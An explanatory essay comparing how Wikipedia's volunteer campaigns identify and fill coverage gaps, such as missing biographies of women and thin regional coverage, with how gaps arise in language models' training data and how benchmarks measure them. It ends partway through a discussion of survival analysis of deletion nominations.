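# What Wikipedia's efforts to close coverage gaps teach about correcting what language models know

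## How an encyclopedia and a language model come to have gaps

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. By 2020 it held almost 56 million articles, and roughly 500,000 people a month were editing it in more than 160 languages, according to *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020). Some people, places and languages have long articles, while others have a paragraph or nothing. Since 2004, groups of volunteers have organised campaigns to fill the gaps.

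Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have a similar problem. They learn to predict text from a very large collection of existing text, and tend to answer well on subjects that come up often in that collection and badly on subjects that rarely do. The people who choose the training text therefore face a similar task to Wikipedia's organisers, who have spent two decades working out what is missing, adding it and seeing whether it stays.

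A coverage gap is a subject that a reference work or a model treats less fully than it should by some stated baseline. The baseline is the list or population used to measure coverage, such as all professors in a field. Without one, the complaint that Wikipedia has too few articles about chemists has no definite meaning. Wikimedia's taxonomy uses a wider term, "knowledge gap", which also includes disparities in who reads and who contributes. Many of Wikipedia's gaps come from systemic bias, which is the unintended skew in coverage that results from who contributes and which sources exist. In Wikipedia's essay on systemic bias, editors call this more troubling than vandalism, which software can often find and undo.

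### How a Wikipedia article comes to exist

Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief to assign subjects, so an article starts because a volunteer wants to write it, often for personal reasons. Mabeenot (2014) interviewed nine members of a project against bias in *Countering Systemic Bias*, published in Wikipedia's community newspaper. One member had come to fill gaps on the writer Maya Angelou out of personal interest.

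Who volunteers therefore affects which subjects get covered. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) describes a 2008 survey in which more than 80% of editors were men. People chose whether to respond, so the exact figure is unreliable, but later studies with better samples revised the estimate and still found that most editors were men. Wikipedia's essay on systemic bias also reports that 83% of edits come from the Global North.

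The volunteer then needs sources, because Wikipedia's rules allow an article only to summarise what others have published. Sources are uneven too. According to Wikipedia's essay on systemic bias, an editor is more likely to cite a 2007 story on the BBC's website than a 1967 edition of the newspaper *Večernje novosti*, regardless of which is more reliable. Newspapers also cover some people far more than others. In 13 major US newspapers between 1983 and 2008, 1% of names received 40% of the mentions, and men's names appeared four times as often as women's. Even editors who perfectly represented the world's population would inherit much of that skew if they worked from those papers.

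Sources also determine whether a subject may have its own article. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, editors presume that a subject merits one if reliable sources independent of it have covered it directly and in detail. A book-length history of IBM counts towards IBM's notability, but a passing mention of a high-school jazz band in a newspaper article about Bill Clinton does not count towards the band's. Wikipedia is meant to cover a subject only after the outside world has taken notice, so the guideline describes the encyclopedia as "a lagging indicator".

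Any editor may challenge an article after it is published. If nobody can produce adequate sources, editors merge the article into a broader one or delete it, and insisting that sources must exist somewhere seldom persuades anyone. Hill and Shaw report research in which women and people of colour were less likely to have articles than white men of similar notability. If that comparison is sound, a shortage of sources can't fully explain the gap, and either the volunteers' choice of subjects or the reviewing must also skew coverage.

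### How a model comes to know a fact

Bernard Makuza was prime minister of Rwanda from 2000 to 2011, a fact that is easy to look up. Before a model can state it, the fact has to go through a long series of steps, usually without any person looking at it.

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the web. A quality filter, which is either a rule or a trained classifier, decides which documents stay in. Deduplication then removes duplicate and near-duplicate documents. Developers also set each source's mixing ratio, meaning its share of the training text, and may add synthetic data, which is text written by a model. A page about Makuza can be removed by the filter, or it can be kept but have little effect on the model because its source makes up a small share of the training text.

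Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm compares this with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token a little more probable. For a token $x_t$, the quantity that training pushes down is

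$$-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. After the words "the prime minister of Rwanda in 2005 was", this loss is small if the model gives "Bernard" a high probability and large if it doesn't.

Models learn rare facts poorly under this procedure. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, explains why. If a fact $f$ appears in the training text with probability $p(f)$, its expected effect on the weights is proportional to $p(f)$. A fact in one document out of ten million therefore changes the weights, on average, a ten-thousandth as much as a fact in one document out of a thousand, and updates from more common material often overwrite that small change. Facts that appear in very few documents are called long-tail facts, after the shape of the distribution, in which a few facts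 are very frequent and most are rare.

Taken literally, the proportionality overstates the handicap of rare facts. Once a model predicts a common fact well, it has almost no error left to correct, so most repetitions of that fact are redundant. But rare facts are also at a disadvantage because a model can often lower its loss by learning what is typical instead of what is true of the individual. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may take for a peasant. That guess is reasonable given the population, but it doesn't help with a particular person.

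Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Even when a fact is in the weights, the model may not state it. After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often to make it helpful and cautious. According to Badhe and colleagues, this can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. The procedure that picks each output token also commonly discards improbable candidates, which may include the correct rare name. Retrieval avoids much of this by giving the model documents to read when it answers.

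Readers can tell that Wikipedia lacks an article when a search finds nothing or a link is red. Gaps in a language model are harder to notice because models often answer questions about rare subjects with fluent false statements. For example, someone who asks a weak model who headed Rwanda's government in 2005 may get the wrong name and no warning.

### Absent, thin and skewed coverage

Campaigners traditionally defined a gap as a missing article. Wikimedia Research's *Knowledge Gaps* (2019), a white paper on the research needed to close gaps, criticised that definition as too narrow. It divided content gaps into selection (whether the content is present), extent (how much of it there is) and framing (whose priorities and perspectives it reflects).

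Makuza does have an article on English Wikipedia. According to Wikipedia's essay on systemic bias, as of 2022 it was much shorter than the one on Jennifer Wilbanks, an American who made the news by running away before her wedding. The article on the Second Congo War, the deadliest conflict in sixty years, was likewise shorter than the one on the Falklands War, which killed fewer than a thousand people. The Makuza and Congo articles are examples of thin coverage. The essay also includes an example of skewed coverage, a 2015 version of the article "Harbor" whose opening listed three examples, all in California. Editors picked these cases to make a point, so they illustrate the kinds of gap but don't show how common each one is.

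Skew is the hardest of these to count. The gap index that Meta-Wiki's *Knowledge Gaps Index/Measurement/Content* documents covers selection and extent only. Part of its measure of extent is a "standard quality" rating, which an article earns by meeting at least five of six conditions:

- a length of at least 8 kilobytes
- at least seven sections
- at least four references
- at least one image
- at least one category
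- at least two links to other pages of the wiki

An article on harbours whose examples all came from California could meet all six criteria. *Visibility layers* raises the same question about gender, asking whether the gap lies only in which biographies exist or also in their length, quality and centrality.

Models have all of these gaps. Events after the cutoff date are absent from their training text. Text on rare diseases is sparse, and in one test that Badhe and colleagues cite, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases observed, even when the prompt included the patient's relevant signs. Models show skew when they apply Western norms to other places or conflate the histories of distinct indigenous peoples.

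Missing coverage is harder to tell from thin coverage in a model than in an encyclopedia, though. Anyone can check whether Wikipedia has a page on Makuza, but a model's wrong answer about him looks the same whether its training text had no documents about him or twenty from which it learned too little.

### Two decades of campaigns

The campaigns began with WikiProject Countering Systemic Bias, which editors of English Wikipedia started in 2004. A WikiProject is a loose group of editors who coordinate their work on a theme. This one addressed the whole range of biases. Its members draw attention to neglected subjects and organise editing tasks, and according to Mabeenot, they also aim to encourage neglected perspectives among editors as well as in articles.

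In 2010 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, began a pilot programme in which students in university courses improved articles on academic subjects. Three years later the programme became a separate non-profit, the Wiki Education Foundation, which recruits instructors in the United States and Canada to have their students edit Wikipedia instead of writing a research paper.

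Art+Feminism, which began in February 2014, relied mainly on edit-a-thons, organised events where people write or improve Wikipedia articles together, in this case about women artists. The first year's campaign drew 600 volunteers to 30 events, and the second drew 1,300 to 70 events in 17 countries. Roger Bamkin and Rosie Stephenson-Goodknight founded Women in Red in July 2015 at Wikipedia's annual community conference, held that year in Mexico City. The project creates biographies of women and articles on women's works and concerns, and is named after the red links that mark articles nobody has written yet.

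These later campaigns are easier to assess than the 2004 project because they are narrower. Researchers can count biographies of women month by month, which they can't do for systemic bias as such. They have measured what several of the campaigns achieved. Some have also looked for spillover, the effect of an addition on other subjects, such as extra attention to the pages that a new biography links to.

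### Wikipedia inside the training data

Wikipedia has been a staple of training data for language models since their early days, though it would be a useful comparison even if no model had ever trained on it. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022) reports that it supplied more than half of the text for BERT, Google's influential language model of 2018. It is also a substantial part of The Pile, an open collection of training text, and of snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI left Wikipedia out of WebText, a collection used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but only because other datasets already included it. According to *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024), developers of much larger models have often weighted English Wikipedia heavily, so its influence exceeds its small share of all available text.

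It is unclear how far this holds for the newest models, because leading developers do not publish their training mixtures, including the share that comes from Wikipedia.

Some of the content on a Wikipedia page also never reaches a model. Developers convert each article's raw markup to plain text, and Johnson and Lescak describe large differences in how they do it. One published pipeline drops tables, lists and reference sections, along with whole articles that consist of lists. A volunteer who adds forty neglected scientists to a list may therefore help human readers without changing what a model trained on that pipeline's output learns. The conversion can also drop text that editors pull into an article automatically from another page.

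Wikipedia is also used to test language models. SQuAD, a well-known set of reading-comprehension questions, draws on Wikipedia passages, and so does Wikitext, a test of how well a model predicts text. Training sets usually include nearly all articles regardless of quality, but these tests are more selective. Johnson and Lescak note that Wikitext uses articles that editors have rated among the best, while SQuAD uses articles with a high PageRank, a score that rises with the number and standing of the pages linking to an article. Articles on subjects that Wikipedia neglects are unlikely to meet either condition, so a model's lack of information about those subjects may not lower its scores.

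Developers have also used Wikipedia as an example of good text when training quality filters, so that web pages resembling an encyclopedia are more likely to be kept in the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. Wikipedia, which has its own biases, can therefore affect which other documents a model is trained on.

### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from Wikipedia applies to model training only if the mechanism behind it also operates in training. Similar gaps don't show that it does, especially since models are trained on Wikipedia and can inherit its gaps. A model may be weak on Rwandan politicians simply because Wikipedia is, even if the two systems share no mechanism that produces gaps.

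Hill and Shaw write that researchers still know little about when findings about Wikipedia's organisation apply elsewhere. They also studied a transfer in the opposite direction, taking practices for welcoming newcomers that had long succeeded in traditional organisations and trying them on Wikipedia. The practices seemed to have little effect on whether newcomers stayed.

Wikipedia and language models both have gaps because they depend on written sources. Nobody can write a proper Wikipedia article about a person whom no publication has covered, and no model can learn about that person from text that doesn't exist. But web text includes forums, blogs and company sites that Wikipedia's editors would reject as evidence of notability, so a model may have learned about subjects that could never have an article. Volunteers' interests also shape Wikipedia's coverage, but they have no close equivalent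 in training. The nearest is the choice of sources and filters by a developer's staff, so a lesson about recruiting editors would need separate evidence before anyone applied it to models.

A good Wikipedia article serves every reader who looks for it from the day it is published, so a campaign can assume that writing the article closes the gap. That assumption does not hold in the same way for knowledge stored in a model's weights, because a good document is one among billions in the training set and changes the weights only slightly each time the model trains on it. A model that retrieves the article when it answers, however, is in much the same position as a person who has looked it up, provided that the search finds it.

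## Measuring a gap: the choice of baseline

About 17% of the biographies on English Wikipedia are about women. The gap could be enormous or almost zero, depending on what share one thinks women ought to have. Researchers have tried at least four baselines for that share, with very different results.

### The population, other encyclopedias and the professions

The simplest baseline is the world's population. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) gives women's share of it as 49.6%, averaged over 2000 to 2022. In the paper's dataset, 126,849 biographies, or 17.13%, were about women. To raise that share to 49.6%, editors would have to write roughly 477,000 more biographies of women and none of men.

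In *Gender Gap Through Time and Space*, Klein and Konieczny (2015) point out that women's raw share of Wikipedia biographies reflects two causes: for most of history women had little access to the positions that make people notable, and Wikipedia's mostly male editors prefer to write about men. Editors can change only the second. The raw share also moves slowly, because it includes every biography written since 2001. Women's share of each year's new biographies is a better measure of what editors do now. Yunus and colleagues found that this share rose from 6.98% in 2001 to 23.24% in 2022.

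Reagle and Rhue (2011) used other reference works as the baseline. According to Klein and Konieczny's summary, the study compared Wikipedia with *Britannica*, and both with several other English-language works. Wikipedia had more biographies of women than *Britannica* because it was many times larger, but its omissions were more skewed by gender, particularly among lesser-known people. This baseline is fairer to editors because someone else has already judged each person worth an entry. But the other works have their own biases, and a woman they all omit isn't counted as missing from Wikipedia.

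A census of a profession avoids this by counting everyone who holds a certain job, whether or not anyone has written about them. Using it can reverse the result. Suppose a field has 300 women and 700 men, and that 10% of the women and 8% of the men have articles. Women are the subject of only 30 of the field's 86 biographies, which is a gap against women if the baseline is the general population. But women in the field are more likely than men to have an article, so with the census as the baseline, the gap is against men.

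This has started to happen with real professors. *Women in blue?*, a research review by Bayer and Czarking0 in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes two such results from 2026. Women in US biology departments were 25% more likely than men to have a Wikipedia biography in 2024, and a German study found a similar advantage.

For the German study, *Who gets a Wikipedia biography?*, Spagert, İnal and Wolf (2026) surveyed 1,839 professors online and checked which of them had an article on German Wikipedia. They used logistic regressions to estimate how each characteristic relates to the odds of having an article, with the others held constant. An odds ratio of 1 means no relation, and 2 means the odds double.

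| Characteristic | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of published articles | 0.999 | 0.110 |
| Awards | 1.007 | 0.781 |
| Press articles | 1.005 | 0.005 |
| Social media activity | 1.248 | 0.002 |
| Networking | 1.433 | 0.012 |
| Being a woman (converted from a coefficient of 0.340) | 1.40 | 0.024 |
| Post at a university of applied sciences | 0.176 | below 0.001 |

Press coverage predicted whether a professor had a Wikipedia article, but publications and awards, the usual signs of academic merit, did not. The odds ratio for press coverage is close to 1, but if it applies to each press article, a hundred of them multiply the odds of having a Wikipedia article by about 1.65. The type of institution mattered most. If a professor at a traditional university had a 50% chance of having a Wikipedia article, an otherwise similar professor at a university of applied sciences, a more vocational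 institution, would have a chance of about 15%.

Spagert, İnal and Wolf found the advantage for women only in STEM subjects, and no effect of gender in others. Their data cover a single point in time, so they can't say whether editing campaigns produced the STEM result. They also relied on professors answering a survey, and those who care about their public profile may be more willing to answer questions about it. If that tendency differs between men and women, the gender estimate is off by an unknown amount.

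Evidence from historical figures suggests the opposite. *Traces Of Unequal Entry Requirement For Illustrious People On Wikipedia* used no outside list and instead compared how well the women and men who already have biographies are connected to the rest of the network. Women had more significant connections than men, which suggests that women need a stronger claim to get a biography, though the difference was narrowing. This result is compatible with the one for living STEM professors, since they are a small and recent group.

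### Estimating how many people are missing

Most occupations, such as engineering, have no list of every member who deserves an article. *Estimating Gender Completeness in Wikipedia* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore borrows a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose rangers tag and release 100 lions, then later catch 80 lions and find tags on 20. If that catch is representative, a quarter of all the lions have tags, so there are about 400.

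On Wikipedia, an edit to someone's article takes the place of a sighting. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the people in an occupation, using DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and infer each person's gender from the name. Leave out names that are too ambiguous.
2. Collect all edits to their articles from January 2019 to December 2023 and divide the period into seven-day windows.
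3. Count the people whose articles had an edit in at least one window. Call this number $D$.
4. Count the people whose articles had edits in exactly one window. Call this number $f_1$, and use it to estimate how many people never turned up.
5. Divide $D$ by the estimated total to get the completeness of the list.

Patel and colleagues' main estimator for the fourth step is the first-order jackknife. In its textbook form, with $n$ windows, the estimated total is

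$$\hat N = D + \frac{n-1}{n} f_1.$$

People who turned up only once were almost missed, so if there are many of them, there are probably others who never turned up. If everyone turned up dozens of times, the list is probably close to complete.

For women engineers, $D$ was 25 and the jackknife estimated a total of 32, so the list was 78% complete. By the formula above, about seven of the women each appeared in only one week. For male engineers, the figures were 785 out of 871, or 90%. But women's coverage was more complete than men's in 13 of the 29 occupations, including science, where the estimates were 98.5% for women and 96.5% for men. Men's coverage was more complete in the other 16.

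The jackknife estimates for all 29 occupations add up to 867 missing women, compared with 20,874 who have articles. On this baseline, Wikipedia needs about 4% more biographies of women, whereas on the population baseline it needs nearly five times as many as it has.

However, there are good reasons to distrust the 4%. Patel and colleagues also ran a second estimator, and it found no missing women engineers. That estimator assumes that every person is equally likely to turn up, which is unrealistic because famous people's articles get far more edits. Still, the disagreement shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of formula.

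A worse problem is that only existing articles can be edited, so some of the "unseen" people may simply have articles that went five years without an edit. Treating them as people without articles means assuming that people without articles resemble the obscure people who have them. If editors systematically overlook some kinds of women, that assumption fails in the cases that matter.

The lists also seem to have been cut short. The estimated total for athletes of both genders was 6,786, but *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) had found 187,828 biographies of athletes in DBpedia's 2014 edition. DBpedia returns at most 10,000 rows per query, according to Yunus and colleagues, and the largest occupations in the 2024 dataset all fall just below that number. The estimate for athletes is less than 4% of the number of biographies already written, so it can't be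 the number of athletes who deserve one. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true totals to check their estimates against. The method may still help editors decide which occupations to work on first, but it is weak evidence that Wikipedia is nearly complete.

### What a count of articles misses

All of these baselines measure only whether a biography exists. Graells-Garrido and colleagues instead compared the contents of 893,380 biographies, of which 15.5% were about women.

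Articles about women and men were almost the same length, averaging 6,013 and 5,955 characters. But equal length doesn't necessarily mean equal treatment, because if women have to be more notable to get an article, their articles should be longer. *Women through the glass ceiling* (Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by comparing how notable the men and women were as well as how editors wrote about them.

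The wording differed more than the length. The infobox, a panel of basic facts beside the article, named a spouse in 6.86% of women's biographies and 1.56% of men's. Graells-Garrido and colleagues then looked for the words most characteristic of each gender in the articles' opening summaries, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(c, w) = \log \frac{p(c, w)}{p(c)\,p(w)}.$$

Here $c$ is a gender and $w$ is a word. The score is zero if the word is equally common in biographies of men and women, and positive if it appears with gender $c$ more often than expected by chance. The top words for men were mostly about sport, such as "played" and "league". The top words for women included "actress", "her husband" and "first woman".

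Part of this reflects occupation, since athletes are the largest class and 91% of them are men. The phrase "her husband", which appeared in 4.1% of women's summaries, is harder to explain by occupation. The study also sorted words into 20 categories of meaning, two of which differed significantly. Women's summaries used more words about sexuality, and men's used more about thinking. With 20 tests at the 5% level, one significant result by chance would be unsurprising. The difference in words about sexuality was the stronger of the two in the summaries, while the difference in words about thinking also appeared in the full articles.

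The other difference was in links. If gender had no bearing on links, women would make up about 15% of the most central biographies, as ranked by PageRank. Women's share was lower among the top-ranked biographies and reached 15% only when the ranking included every linked biography. Men's combined PageRank was 6.55 times women's, compared with the 5.41 expected from men's greater numbers alone. To test whether the general shape of the network explained the excess, Graells-Garrido and colleagues shuffled the links in several ways, including one that kept the number of links into each article the same. The ratio in the shuffled networks never exceeded 5.75.

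A campaign can therefore meet any target for the number of women's biographies and still leave them with few links from other articles. Since SQuAD draws mainly on articles with high PageRank, women probably make up an even smaller share of it than of Wikipedia.

### Regional tests of what models know

The closest equivalent to counting articles for a language model is counting its correct answers to a set of questions. The baseline is the set of facts those questions cover. Most work on these gaps compares countries and regions. WorldBench (2024), an early example by Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, asked models for local economic and social statistics and found that accuracy varied by region.

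In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested what language models know about events. They started from the Wikipedia pages that list a country's notable events in a given year, covering 22 countries and the world as a whole from 2015 to April 2025. They downloaded the news stories and other sources that these pages cite. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote 17,370 questions from these sources and later marked the answers.

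All nine models tested had large regional gaps. In 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The widest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the worst affected. The widest gap was still 40 points when Almeida and colleagues used only events from before 2023, which should have been in all nine models' training data, so recent events don't explain the gaps. Accuracy correlated strongly with a country's GDP (a rank correlation of 0.73) but only weakly with its population (0.15), presumably because rich countries produce more online text per person.

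Newer models have since replaced these ones from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact sizes of the gaps are out of date. The gaps are too wide to come from marking errors, since DeepSeek-V3 agreed with a human marker on 88.5% of a sample of 200 answers. Small samples are a bigger concern. The test has 4,242 questions about the United Kingdom but only 59 in English about Papua New Guinea, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 13 points either way. For the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 144 questions, the margin is about 8 points, still far smaller than the gap.

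Newer models have regional gaps as well. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Annotators picked Wikipedia tables on popular topics and wrote 9,045 questions from them. A typical question asks which of a singer's songs were nominated for a certain award between two dates. The score, F1, penalises both missing items and invented ones. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100. Across model families and sizes, models did best on questions about South and North America and worst on those about Africa and Asia.

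That pattern is hard to see in the overall ListQA score because 78% of the questions are about North America. If a region supplied 2% of the questions, a model's score on that region could fall from 40 to zero and lower its overall score by less than one point.

The ListQA results also indicate that the models could mostly read and organise the facts but had trouble producing them from their weights. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6 to 84.7, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B's rose from 16.0 to 80.5.

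In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) tried to balance the baseline itself. They took places from three map databases and sorted them into 12 groups by national income and population density. They drew from each group separately so that wealthy cities would not dominate. They used computer queries to work out the correct answers, such as the distance between two towns. The 46,060 questions cover 201 countries and territories, but 40% are still about high-income countries and 18% about low-income ones.

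The income gap was much smaller than the gaps in TiEBe. When models answered directly from memory, the difference between high-income and low-income countries ranged from 0.2 points in favour of the low-income group to 5.8 points in favour of the high-income group. But all nine models scored between 12% and 23%, below the 28.8% they would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. When models fail nearly everywhere, there is little room for one region to do worse than another, so the small gap doesn't show that balanced sampling makes the difference disappear.

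When Böckling and colleagues supplied the relevant facts, scores rose and all nine models did worse on low-income countries than on high-income ones, by 2.3 to 9.0 points. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the supplied facts were typically 1.4 times as long for high-income places. The test also mainly measures geometry, so it is weaker evidence than TiEBe or ListQA of what models have learned from text.

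### Events that never become questions

A test built from Wikipedia contains no questions about what Wikipedia leaves out, so it can hide the gap it is meant to find.

Let $L$ stand for an event's being listed on Wikipedia and $K$ for the model's knowing about it. The share of all notable events that the model knows is

$$P(K) = P(L)\,P(K \mid L) + (1 - P(L))\,P(K \mid \text{not } L).$$

A test like TiEBe estimates only $P(K \mid L)$, the share of listed events that a model knows. Suppose Wikipedia lists 90% of the notable events in one country and 20% in another. Suppose also that in both countries a model knows 60% of the listed events and 10% of the rest. It scores 60% on each country, so the test shows no gap. But the model knows 55% of the first country's notable events and 20% of the second's.

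The numbers are invented, but the conditions are realistic. Models train on Wikipedia and on the news stories it cites, so they probably know listed events better than unlisted ones. The lists are also very uneven. For 2015 to 2025, Almeida and colleagues found 4,466 events on the pages for the United Kingdom and 65 on those for Papua New Guinea. Most African countries had so few that including them was impractical. The 41-point gap is therefore the largest only among countries that Wikipedia covers well enough to test.

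Using the news as the baseline instead also misses some events, though different ones. Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, collected 100 statements from each of six world regions, half true and half false. The true ones came from leading news outlets in each region and the false ones from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP. This gives every region equal weight, but it leaves out true statements that no leading outlet reported and false ones that AFP never checked.

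Their results also show how Wikipedia's gaps can affect a model that looks things up. The models, all from 2024, were more accurate on statements from the Global North than on those from the Global South, and access to Wikipedia widened the difference. When Coelho and colleagues supplied the right article for each statement, accuracy exceeded 98%. The models could evidently use good evidence, but Wikipedia supplied less of it for the South.

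Map databases have the same limitation. Many of MultiGlobeQA's questions ask for the nearest place of some type, or how many there are in an area. If a clinic is missing from the map, a model that correctly names it as the nearest is marked wrong. Drawing equal numbers of places from rich and poor countries does not help, because the poor countries' maps are still missing more clinics.

The ecologists' method could provide a partial check on what a test omits. Suppose a regional news archive yields 100 notable events for a country, Wikipedia lists 40, and 20 appear in both. Wikipedia then lists a fifth of the archive's events. If the two sources choose events independently, it also lists about a fifth of all notable events, so the total is about 200. The true total is probably higher, because Wikipedia's editors rely on the news and the sources are therefore not independent. Even so, a rough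 lower bound on the omissions would be more informative than a score that ignores them. Almeida and colleagues recommend adding regional news archives.

### Listing missing articles, sampling missing knowledge

Once Wikipedia's organisers have a baseline, they can find the gap by checking it against Wikipedia's articles. For example, someone with a staff list of a university's engineers can search for each name and give volunteers those without an article. Two people who do this from the same staff list on the same day will find the same missing names.

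A tester can't search a model's weights for a fact the way an editor can search Wikipedia. The tester can only ask questions, and the answers depend on how the tester asks. In ListQA, GPT-5.4 mini scored 27.0 when it answered at once and 36.2 when it could reason first. Its weights were the same both times, so they already held some of the facts that had seemed to be missing.

Which model seems to know more also depends on whether "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer. In MultiGlobeQA, Qwen3.5-35B answered 17.3% of all questions correctly from memory, but 57.4% of those it chose to answer. Gemini 3 Flash, which rarely declined, answered 22.7% of all questions correctly and 24.3% of those it chose to answer. A correct answer also doesn't prove knowledge. Depending on the model, 63% to 91% of correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, and only one of the nine models did better on those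 questions than it would have by always answering "false".

Accuracy also varies with the language of the questions. Almeida and colleagues translated theirs into the main language of each non-English-speaking country. Average accuracy changed by less than 3 points for 10 of 16 countries, but fell sharply for Ethiopia (Amharic) and Papua New Guinea (Tok Pisin). Some of that drop may be due to the translations, which also came from DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2-72B lost accuracy largely because it refused more often in languages other than English. Böckling and colleagues used translations corrected by human speakers and found a spread of at most 5.7 points across 17 languages when models answered from memory. However, they left the instructions in English and did not include Amharic or Tok Pisin.

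## How sourcing rules and data filters decide what gets in

A Wikipedia editor can write an article about an overlooked scientist in an afternoon, but other volunteers may reject it or later delete it. Before a language model trains on a web page about the same scientist, programs rather than volunteers score the page and keep or drop it. Both systems are meant to keep out bad material, but they can also keep out the subjects that a correction effort is trying to add.

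### From draft to deletion debate

Experienced editors can publish an article directly. Newcomers often submit a draft first, and a volunteer reviewer accepts it or sends it back. The reviewer judges the draft and its references as they stand, so they can reject a thinly sourced draft even if its subject is eminent.

The biography of Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded the Black Fashion Museum, is a disputed example. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) describes an editor removing it from the encyclopedia although it linked to seven credible sources. Wikipedia's community newspaper reviewed the study in *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility* (Bayer, 2021), and the editor Andy Mabbett pointed out in a comment that the page was still a draft and that its seven citations were to only two sources. After the draft was rejected, someone added a third source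 that established Lane's notability.

Editors can still remove an article after publication. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) describes four procedures. Speedy deletion is for clear cases such as vandalism, proposed deletion is for cases where nobody is likely to object, and a variant of proposed deletion covers unsourced biographies of living people. Doubtful cases go to a public debate called Articles for Deletion, which any editor can start by nominating an article. The debate is open to anyone and lasts about a week. An administrator then decides whether to keep the article, delete it, merge it into another or replace it with a redirect. If the participants can't agree, the article stays.

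Wikipedia has a separate notability guideline for academics, with eight criteria. Meeting any one of them is enough, according to *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions* (XOR'easter and Bayer, 2023). So a heavily cited researcher can qualify without any newspaper coverage.

### The Donna Strickland case

Donna Strickland, a Canadian physicist, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics for her work on laser pulses. She had no Wikipedia article when the prize was announced on 2 October. Volunteers published one about an hour and a half later, according to the South China Morning Post's *Donna Strickland*. Articles on her two co-winners had existed since 2005.

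Two earlier attempts to add a biography of Donna Strickland had failed. An editor created one in March 2014, and within six minutes another had flagged it for speedy deletion. Bayer checked the page's history and found that the stated reason was copyright infringement, although Tripodi presents the flag as a judgement on Strickland's achievements. The second attempt was a draft submitted in March 2018. A reviewer rejected it in May for lack of notability, according to The National Interest's *Why Did Donna Strickland Not Have a Wikipedia Page?* (2018).

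Strickland probably met Wikipedia's notability guideline for academics at the time. The Canadian Encyclopedia lists her as a Fellow of the Optical Society of America from 2008. XOR'easter, a Wikipedia editor, notes that Fellows of the IEEE, an engineering society, are notable under the guideline's third criterion. If Optical Society Fellows also qualify, Strickland had met the guideline for ten years. But the reviewer did not apply it to her, and in most of those years nobody submitted an article about her.

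Strickland's case is weak evidence of sexism on its own, though it is often cited as such. Wiki Education's *Help ensure women like Donna Strickland are represented on Wikipedia* (2018) counted 91 science laureates since 2007 and found that 12 of them, or about one in eight, had no biography until after the prize. Strickland was one of the 12. Larger samples are needed to tell whether Wikipedia misses women more often.

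### Who gets nominated for deletion

Tripodi spent hundreds of hours at 15 edit-a-thons and other Wikipedia events. Organisers complained that other editors nominated new biographies of women for deletion almost at once, sometimes during the event. To see whether this was a general pattern, Tripodi collected 22,174 biographies nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020.

In that period, 17% to 18% of all biographies were about women, but more than 25% of those nominated for deletion were. About 25% of the nominated biographies of women and 17% of those of men survived. Tripodi calls each survival a "miscategorization", meaning that the nominator had mistaken a notable person for a non-notable one.

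On these figures, editors were about 1.6 times as likely to nominate a woman's biography for deletion as a man's. Women's biographies survived the debates more often, but this offset only part of the difference. A woman's biography was still about 1.4 times as likely as a man's to go through a debate that didn't end in a decision to keep it.

Bayer objects that a raw difference in rates doesn't establish bias, and compares the study to a case at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 its graduate division admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but statisticians who accounted for the departments people applied to found a small bias in favour of women. On Wikipedia, editors may scrutinise new articles more than old ones, and women's biographies are newer on average. Beginners, who write many of the campaign biographies, may also write weaker articles.

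Bayer also questions what it means for a biography to survive a deletion debate. Tripodi treats women's lower deletion rate in the debates as evidence of bias, whereas other researchers would have seen bias in a higher rate. But the two approaches measure bias at different steps. Nominators could be too quick to doubt women's notability even if the debates are fair, and then a larger share of the nominated women's biographies would survive.

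Huq and Ciampaglia dealt with the objection about new articles. They assembled 1,975,779 biographies covering January 2001 to November 2023 and applied survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. In their model, the rate at which editors nominate an article of age $t$ is

$$\lambda(t \mid X) = \lambda_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_n X_n}.$$

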